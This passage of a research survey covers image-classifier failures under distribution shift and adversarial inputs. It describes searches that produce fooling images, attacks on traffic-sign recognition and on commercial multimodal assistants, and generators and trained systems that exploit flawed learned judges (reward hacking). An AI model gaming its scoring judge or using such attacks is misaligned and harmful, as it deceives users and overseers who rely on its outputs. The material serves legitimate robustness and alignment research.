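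Two papers from 2025 question the benchmarks themselves. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) note that on many popular benchmarks ordinary training gives the best OOD accuracy, and improving ID accuracy improves it further, even though spurious cues ought to hurt it. They conclude that these benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they were meant to test. In the example, this would be a test set in which the background measurement never changed sign. Weighing both measurements equally would then be best on both the training and test sets, so a method that ignored the background could not do better.

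The argument seems sound, because a benchmark on which spurious cues keep working can't show whether a network would cope if they stopped. But if the new photographs people encounter mostly preserve the old cues, as ImageNetV2 largely does, the rising line correctly describes how networks will perform on them. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that ordinary training on very large data sets guarantees good performance in use.

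In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based search called OODSelect to look for subsets of an OOD test set on which the usual trend breaks down. On widely used benchmarks, they found subsets where higher ID accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy. Some of these subsets contained over half of the test set.

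A trend can hold across a whole test set but reverse on most of its pictures. Suppose network B has higher ID accuracy than network A. On 55% of the new pictures, A scores 60% and B scores 55%. On the remaining 45%, A scores 70% and B scores 85%. Overall, B scores 68.5% and A scores 64.5%, as the trend predicts, even though B does worse on the larger group of pictures.

A search for pictures on which good networks do badly will always find some by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the subsets are large and the pictures in them have something in common. It is harder to establish whether the common element is a spurious cue, because pictures can be unusually difficult for good networks for other reasons, such as wrong labels. Either way, a hospital or car maker that chooses the network with the better average accuracy will get worse results on patients or streets that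 resemble the subset.

### Satellite images across regions, seasons and sensors

In the satellite image benchmark that Miller and colleagues used, networks assign images to 62 kinds of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. On images from later years, in-distribution accuracy very closely predicts accuracy in the worst region, but accuracy in that region is low. The ordinary network in Li, Kumar and Pathak's comparison reached only 27.5%.

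Classifiers usually perform worst on images from Africa. A shortage of training images does not seem to fully explain this, since Africa has the second-fewest, while Oceania has even fewer and generally does better. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* also blames the shortage of data from Africa and Oceania. The paper introduces a larger data set to test transfer between world regions, and the recent generalisation methods it tried all performed about equally weakly on it.

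In *EarthShift* (2026), Doerksen and Kerner tested whether the newest satellite models do any better. These are geospatial foundation models, large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery so that users can adapt them to many tasks. They ran eight of these models on 11 tasks covering five types of shift, using pairs of ID and OOD data sets that differ in source, date, place or sensor. The models performed around 20% worse on the OOD data (the abstract says 15 to 20%), whatever their size, architecture or training. General-purpose vision models and networks trained only on labelled examples were about as robust as the geospatial models. When they fine-tuned whole networks, no model had the highest effective robustness on more than two of the five types of shift.

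Pretraining on satellite images apparently does not bring the large gains on satellite shifts that CLIP's pretraining on varied web pictures brought on ImageNet's natural shifts. Perhaps the pretraining data has to include the kind of change found in the new data. Miller and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their finding that pretraining on ImageNet put wildlife-camera networks on a different trend line but left satellite networks on the usual one. ImageNet may teach networks to cope with changes of viewpoint, which doesn't help with satellite images because they are always taken from directly above.

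A drop in accuracy is worse when the user can't tell that it has happened. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) reports tests of a released crop classifier on three continents, without retraining and under conditions close to actual use. Accuracy fell gradually as conditions moved further from the training data. Outside the growing season, the model failed and nothing in its output warned the user. The results also depended on whether the images matched the crops' seasonal stages of growth. The test covered only one model and left out the location and date information it was built to accept, and that omission may explain some of the lost accuracy.

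Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this kind of false confidence. They froze 16 networks, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and then simulated clouds and other disturbances in the test images. Their main measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

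where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right on 36% of them has an ECE of 0.44.

That is the average for the satellite-trained networks under cloud of severity 3, on the two data sets where every network received the same colour images. Networks trained on ordinary photographs averaged 0.25. On clean images the two groups were almost equal, at 0.023 and 0.024, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the difference. The networks' accuracy ranking on clean images was also a poor guide to their ranking at severity 3.

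Thick cloud hides the ground, so classifiers are expected to lose accuracy under it, but they can also remain too confident. A common safeguard is to let a classifier withhold its answer when its confidence is low. Lehmann and colleagues found that at the highest cloud severity, the models still answered nearly every time, with a mean accuracy of 15%. Neither rescaling the confidences on clean data nor averaging several models solved this. Another type of classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear images.

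### Photographs chosen because a network failed

Standard classifiers at first scored close to zero on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. The low scores come largely from this selection, since the ResNet-50 has to score about 0% on such a set wherever the pictures come from. They are therefore weak evidence of a worse failure than the one on Camelyon17.

Other networks also do badly on photographs chosen because one network got them wrong, to the extent that they make the same mistakes. Suppose two networks each get 75 of 100 photographs from a single source right, and 20 of their mistakes are on the same photographs. The second network then gets only five of the first one's 25 failures right, so its accuracy drops from 75% to 20% even though the source hasn't changed. If their mistakes were unrelated, its accuracy on those 25 would stay near 75%.

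Accuracy should therefore recover quickly in networks that differ more from the ResNet-50, and it did. By 2021, EfficientNet-L2 was only 3.4 points less accurate on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, and zero-shot CLIP was a point more accurate on ImageNet-A, at 77.2%. ImageNet-A is somewhat easier in one respect, because it has 200 classes instead of 1,000. Size also matters, since the smaller CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026 gets about 48% of ImageNet-A pictures right.

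ImageNet-A showed that every standard network of its time could misclassify the same ordinary photographs. The near-zero score does not estimate accuracy in any real setting, because the dataset includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to test multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The photographs came from existing collections, including two of street scenes recorded for research on self-driving cars. CLIP and BLIP-2, two image-and-text models, scored how well each object's name fitted the picture containing it. A model flagged an object if its score fell below a threshold or if another class scored higher. Objects flagged by only one model went into an easier OOD set, and objects flagged by both went into a harder one. Typical cases are small things at the edge of a scene and familiar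 things in an unusual form.

The tested model answers two separate questions about each object, whether the picture contains it and whether the picture does not contain it. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Unflagged pairs | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |
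| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79% | 64.54% | 63.22% |

GPT-4o scores 42 points above chance on the unflagged pairs but only 15 points above chance on the hardest ones. The awkward negative question can't explain this gap, because the models answer the same two questions about both sets. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest set from 63.54% to 73.45% but reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on unflagged pairs from 91.95% to 78.13%. All ten models in the study are older, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table is weak evidence about current systems.

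The method also does not fully justify the benchmark's name. The photographs come from public collections of ordinary scenes, including COCO, which Lin and colleagues say developers often use to train such models. A pair counts as "out of distribution" if it was hard for CLIP and BLIP-2, and the comparison set leaves such pairs out, so selection widens the gap by making one set harder and the other easier. Lin and colleagues also tried one to four scoring models and chose two, the setting at which the tested models generally did worst. They took the low scores as a sign that the pictures were further from the models' training data, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

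Models with different designs, not just CLIP, have trouble with the same inconspicuous objects. When Lin and colleagues replaced both scoring models with others, GPT-4o's accuracy on the flagged COCO objects changed by only about two points. Missing such objects can be dangerous whether or not they count as a distribution shift, as when a car overlooks a half-hidden pedestrian.

### Small movements of the camera

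Researchers can also search for failures in synthetic images. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of 3D objects, with camera and lighting settings drawn evenly from fixed ranges. The settings were unrelated to the labels, so there was no spurious cue to learn. A ResNet trained on these images reached 75% accuracy on new ones from the same ranges.

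The search starts with an image that the network labels correctly. It renders a batch of images with slightly different camera settings, keeps the directions of change that bring the network closest to an error, and repeats. Changing the camera position led to an error in over 71% of cases, with an average change of only 1.83%. Changing the lighting led to an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. All these images were rendered with settings inside the ranges used for training.

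These are adversarial examples by the definition used for pixel attacks, since a search aimed at the network produced them. But they involve no artificial noise, and a real camera could record something similar. A robot moving round a chair will pass through such positions by accident. How often depends on the network's average error, about one view in four for the ResNet, rather than the 71%, which measures what a search can find.

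With an average error that high, it isn't surprising that most correctly classified views have a misclassified one nearby. But Madan and colleagues found the same thing in networks that classified more than 99% of random test points correctly. These networks were trained on artificial points instead of pictures. Until the training set became very large, the search found an error close to nearly every correctly classified point. Preventing this took almost 100 times as much data in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions, ten million training points were not enough.

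Madan and colleagues report a result similar to the one for the tumour slides. In one network, their search found errors near only 14% of points. When they retrained that network from different random starting weights, it found errors near 99%. Networks that perform alike on a random test can therefore differ greatly in how often they fail on nearby inputs.

### What marks the harmful shifts

The size of the visible change is a poor predictor of how badly a classifier will fail. Pencil sketches differ from photographs much more visibly than one hospital's slides differ from another's, yet CLIP loses about 20 points on sketches while some tumour classifiers lose 45 on slides from a new hospital. In the worst natural cases, the new data change something that was constant throughout the training data or correlated with the label, such as a dye, a ruler or the time of year. The ID test set has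 the same constant or correlation, so networks that depend on it still score well there.

The number of independent sources in a training set can matter more than the number of pictures. Camelyon17 has 302,436 training patches, but they come from only three hospitals and so show only three examples of how slides are prepared. Holding back one of these hospitals during training tests generalisation better than holding back random patches, although it checks only one further way of preparing slides. Measuring accuracy separately for each group of images can reveal that a classifier relies on a cue such as scenery, but only if somebody has thought of that cue and labelled the groups.

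High confidence and resistance to attacks are not strong evidence that a network will work on new data. Lehmann and colleagues' networks lost most of their accuracy under cloud but stayed confident, and a network that resists attacks can still rely on the background. Disagreement among equally accurate networks is a better warning. It can show that some of them must be failing on the new slides, but the hospital has to label some of its own slides to find out which.

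## When does vulnerability to chosen inputs matter in practice?

A classifier's error rate on new photographs predicts how often it will fail in use only if nobody picks the photographs for their effect on the classifier. If someone does, the average error rate is a poor predictor, and the damage depends on what that person wants and can do. A program that searches for images that score highly can have the same effect, even if nobody intends harm.

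### How a few attackers change the error count

Take an image service that handles a million pictures a day and mislabels one ordinary picture in 10,000. It makes 100 errors a day. Now let one per cent of the pictures come from attackers who succeed 95% of the time. Their 10,000 pictures cause 9,500 errors and the other 990,000 cause 99, so the total is about 9,600. With e for the error rate on ordinary pictures, s for the attackers' success rate and q for the share of pictures they send, the overall error rate is

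$$E=(1-q)\,e+q\,s$$

| Attacked pictures a day | Errors on ordinary pictures | Errors on attacked pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 105 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 950 | 1,050 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9,500 | 9,599 |

About 105 attacked pictures, roughly one in 9,500, are enough to double the number of errors. Better accuracy on ordinary pictures barely helps. With a tenth as many natural errors, the total in the bottom row would still be about 9,510. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites a more extreme case from an artificial data set, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random test points. At that rate the service would make one natural error every 100 days.

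The 95% is only an illustration, since the standard attacks use the network's weights, which most real attackers don't have.

The same arithmetic shows when a defence is worth its cost. If a defence loses a points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains b points on attacked ones, it reduces total errors only when the attacked share is above

$$q^{*}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

In Taori and colleagues' comparison of two ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 13.7 points and raised accuracy under attack by about 39 points, so q* is about 26%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison in which one defended network was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended network was never the best choice, although it resisted attacks better than the undefended one. These thresholds are probably too low, because a stronger attack would reduce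 the defended networks' advantage.

The formula also gives every error the same weight, although one error by a filter for illegal images may matter more than a thousand errors on someone's holiday photos. It treats the share of attacks as fixed, but an attacker who profits from an error will repeat it and target the images where errors benefit them most.

### Which attackers need an invisible change?

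Most research on defences assumes that the attacker is given an ordinary picture and can change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face this limit. They grouped attackers by what each could submit and looked for a plausible case of each kind.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture, altered so that nobody could tell it from the original | none they found compelling |
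| A given picture, altered visibly but with its content intact | a pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | a banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
| Anything that carries a certain content | an advertisement in a spam image |
| Anything at all | a thief's attempt to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition |

Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to avoid detection, since viewers don't mind if the edges are missing. An invisible change might help some attackers avoid detection for longer, but the researchers found no product or service where an attacker would have to give up if the change were visible. They also thought that most attackers would choose something simpler. Papers on defences often mention a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car fails to recognise. An attacker could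 instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the classifier to get an image wrong. Any defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified images, as adversarial training usually does, makes this attack easier.

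Resistance to small changes may also give no protection against visible ones. The best defence for handwritten digits in 2018 had withstood many attempts to break it within its perturbation budget. When Gilmer and colleagues altered the background freely and left the digit readable, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also caused a misclassification, after a median of six tries.

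Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and are shared by different models, and that it matters little how much of image space a classifier gets wrong. For example, the one-step attack picks out a vanishingly small set of images that nearly always contains an error. The table of attacked pictures above supports his argument, since a rare kind of input can cause nearly all the errors if somebody can produce it on demand. This is consistent with the main finding about which attackers exist.

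By 2019 the critics were calling for robustness to be measured much more broadly, with harder and more varied test sets instead of a fixation on tiny perturbations. They saw adversarial examples as the worst case of distribution shift, and attributed vulnerability to both adversarial examples and other shifts to a reliance on superficial patterns. One of their examples was a network that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail, in filtered pictures that look plain grey to people. Later evidence on natural shifts supports their call for broader tests more firmly than their claim of a common cause.

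### Road signs and image-reading assistants

Attacks can work on physical objects, but their success in the laboratory has been a poor guide to their success against commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models, using stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the car's recognition system. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But an attack could succeed every time against a particular function of a particular car, so the low average does not show that every car is safe.

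A likely reason for the failures is that once a car's system has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If the attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, it hides the sign with probability pⁿ. An attack that works 90% of the time would hide a sign through 20 such moments only about 12% of the time. (Neighbouring camera frames are not independent, so the true figure would be higher.) Memory helps an attack that makes a car detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. So whether a weakness in the classifier makes the car vulnerable depends on the rest of the system.

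Assistants built on multimodal models pose the most serious challenge to Gilmer and colleagues' conclusion. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) subtly altered pictures so that commercial assistants responded as if the pictures showed something other than what a person would see. They tested six systems in use at the time, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or pass prohibited images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The researchers used well-known techniques and had no access to the systems' weights.

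They argue that the harm here depends on the change being hard to see. A user who asks an assistant whether a news photograph is genuine assumes that they are both looking at the same thing. If the picture looks normal, the user has no warning that the assistant's confident answer is about something else. Training the assistant to be honest or to refuse harmful requests does not help, because it is not disobeying its rules.

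This largely supplies the example that was missing in 2018, though it does not quite fit the strictest limit. The user has usually never seen the original photograph, so the altered one only has to look ordinary, and slight graininess might pass. The example fits better with attackers whose input must not look suspicious. The practical point still holds, because a small perturbation is a convenient way to meet that looser requirement.

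Such attacks have limits. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who completely controls what the assistant perceives. Even this attacker could not make an assistant with access to current news announce a famous person's death in answer to a direct question, because the assistant would find no other report of it. But a real attacker can try many pictures in private and use only those that work, so the measured success rates may understate the danger.

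Two later papers give examples from newer systems. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) shows GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 describing a scene chosen by the attacker. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) does the same for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, all three reported a dog where the original picture showed a panda. These hand-picked examples show that the weakness still existed in 2026, but we can't use them to estimate how often attacks succeed.

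### Searching for a high score

Selection can concentrate errors even when nobody wants the classifier to fail. Suppose an archive holds 10 million photographs, 1,000 of which show a starfish. A classifier recognises 95% of the starfish and wrongly reports a starfish in 1 of every 10,000 other photographs. A search for starfish then returns 950 correct photographs and about 1,000 wrong ones. The classifier is very accurate on a random photograph from the archive, but more than half the search results are wrong.

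A program that creates new pictures can go much further, because it isn't limited to what the archive contains. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that altered images at random, measured a network's confidence in each class, and kept the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. In their ImageNet experiments, which used AlexNet, median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds when the program evolved regular patterns. This was about the same as for natural photographs, though people could not recognise the objects. When the program altered each pixel separately, the median was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, but 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence.

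Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. The images they got often contained some real evidence of the class, such as the orange of a starfish against blue water or the red stitching of a baseball on white. Repeating such an element many times raised the network's confidence, and removing the copies lowered it. A few distinctive features earned the same score as a whole starfish, so nothing in the search favoured producing the whole animal.

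They then trained a new network with the fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet, this reduced the median confidence the same search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. On handwritten digits, the remedy failed. After 15 rounds of retraining, the search still found meaningless images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

The finding also holds for networks newer than AlexNet. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, and added a simpler search. It starts with a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises confidence in the target class. The table gives the median confidence this search reached and the share of the 1,000 classes in which it succeeded.

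| Network | Median confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed | Classes fooled after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 89.12% | 2.35% | 92.57% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 96.04% | 1.25% | 94.15% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 100.00% | 3.62% | 100.00% |

The resulting images are almost entirely black. The last column is for networks retrained with fooling images as an extra class, and the search had three times as many tries against them. Retraining did work against one older method on the ResNet-50, where median confidence fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, but it didn't make that network harder to fool in general.

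These are standard research networks, and none of them was a leading system in 2025. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) found images that CLIP, a model trained on captions, matched strongly to captions they did not depict. One of these images looked like pure noise. The 2026 work on exponential misalignment also produced noise-like images that CLIP accepted. So the result still holds for ordinary classifiers and for CLIP. It is unknown whether the same searches would work as easily on the largest multimodal systems, but those systems' failures under attack give no reason to expect them to be immune.

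The problem already occurs without an attacker in the training of image generators. Developers often improve a generator by having it produce pictures, scoring them with a model trained to imitate human preferences, and adjusting the generator to score higher. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this can lead to pictures that score highly but are unrealistic and full of visual flaws. The flaws appeared with several scoring models, and combining scores only partly helped. Adding a small model trained to penalise such flaws improved realism considerably.

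### What the image evidence adds to the alignment debate

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. People who work on it disagree about how much to worry about adversarial examples, and they make three separate arguments.

The first argument concerns what networks learn. If a network trained on labelled birds has learned a category that matches birds only on ordinary photographs, then a more powerful system trained on human judgements might learn something that only partly matches what people value. The evidence from images firmly supports the premise, since a network can agree with people on nearly every ordinary picture and still accept a huge number of images that no person would.

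Optimists reply that better training can remove much of the mismatch. If an attacker is allowed large enough changes to fool an adversarially trained digit classifier, the changes start to make sense to people, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4. Gaziv and colleagues' attacks on defended networks also changed people's answers, which suggests that the networks had come to rely on features closer to those people use. Scale may also help. A vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape in 87% of cases where shape and texture disagreed, compared with 96% for people, though changes in training may partly explain its result.

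These results are good evidence that training can bring a network's categories closer to human ones, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for values. Adversarial training needs a rule for which changes the attacker may make and what the right answer is afterwards. The rule is easy for photographs, because changing each colour value by four levels does not turn a cat into a dog. There is no such rule for a business plan, which a small change can ruin. Asking people to judge every altered plan would be slow, and their judgement may also have weaknesses. Even with the easy rule for photographs, adversarial training has not made ImageNet classifiers reliable under attack.

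Optimists also point out that image generators draw convincing faces without anyone specifying that faces have nostrils. The usual reply is that producing a typical example is a different task from finding the highest-scoring one. The flawed pictures from generators trained to maximise a score support this reply, because they show that optimising heavily for an imperfect score can override what a model has learned about how pictures normally look.

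The argument about learned judges is the one most closely connected to the image experiments. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, set it out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment plans use one AI system to train or check another. If training rewards the main system for high scores from its judge, training becomes a search for the judge's mistakes, even if the main system has no intention to deceive. FAR.AI rated this risk as high for training on a learned model of human preferences. It gave a rating of low to medium to imitation of human examples, where nothing rewards an unusually high score, and to tools that only inspect a finished system.

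The evidence from images supports two steps of this argument. A simple search can find mistakes in learned judges, as the nearly black pictures show, and ordinary training does find them, as the image generators show. The evidence only partly supports the claim that the available remedies will fail, because retraining and the extra scoring model each worked in some cases. Experiments with images cannot establish whether the consequences would be catastrophic.

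FAR.AI's main evidence that greater ability does not remove the weakness comes from Go. Its researchers trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the program KataGo in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Many people had expected the problem to disappear once systems outperformed humans. In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These are personal estimates, and they use a lenient definition that counts the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI accepted that a well-aligned system with exploitable weaknesses would not necessarily be dangerous, and was more worried about weaknesses in the judges.

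A third argument is that robust vision is a small version of the whole alignment problem. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so they teach a machine with examples. The machine then agrees with them on average but fails on inputs that random testing almost never finds. Proponents argue that human values are similarly hard to write down, so researchers should solve the easier case of vision first. On this view, adversarial training is not a real solution because it patches failures one at a time.

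Experiments with images support the comparison with AI alignment when it comes to testing. A good average score can hide failures that a search quickly finds, and this isn't specific to images. But the experiments give no reason to think that a fix for image classifiers would also work for an AI system's values, or that alignment depends on finding one first. A researcher can see at a glance that an altered tortoise is still a tortoise, but the effects of an AI system's plan may take years to appear.

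The small version of the problem also remains unsolved. One attempt, presented in 2024 as a step towards alignment, combined predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the design mostly hid the gradient that attackers follow. When they adapted their attacks to it, its accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.
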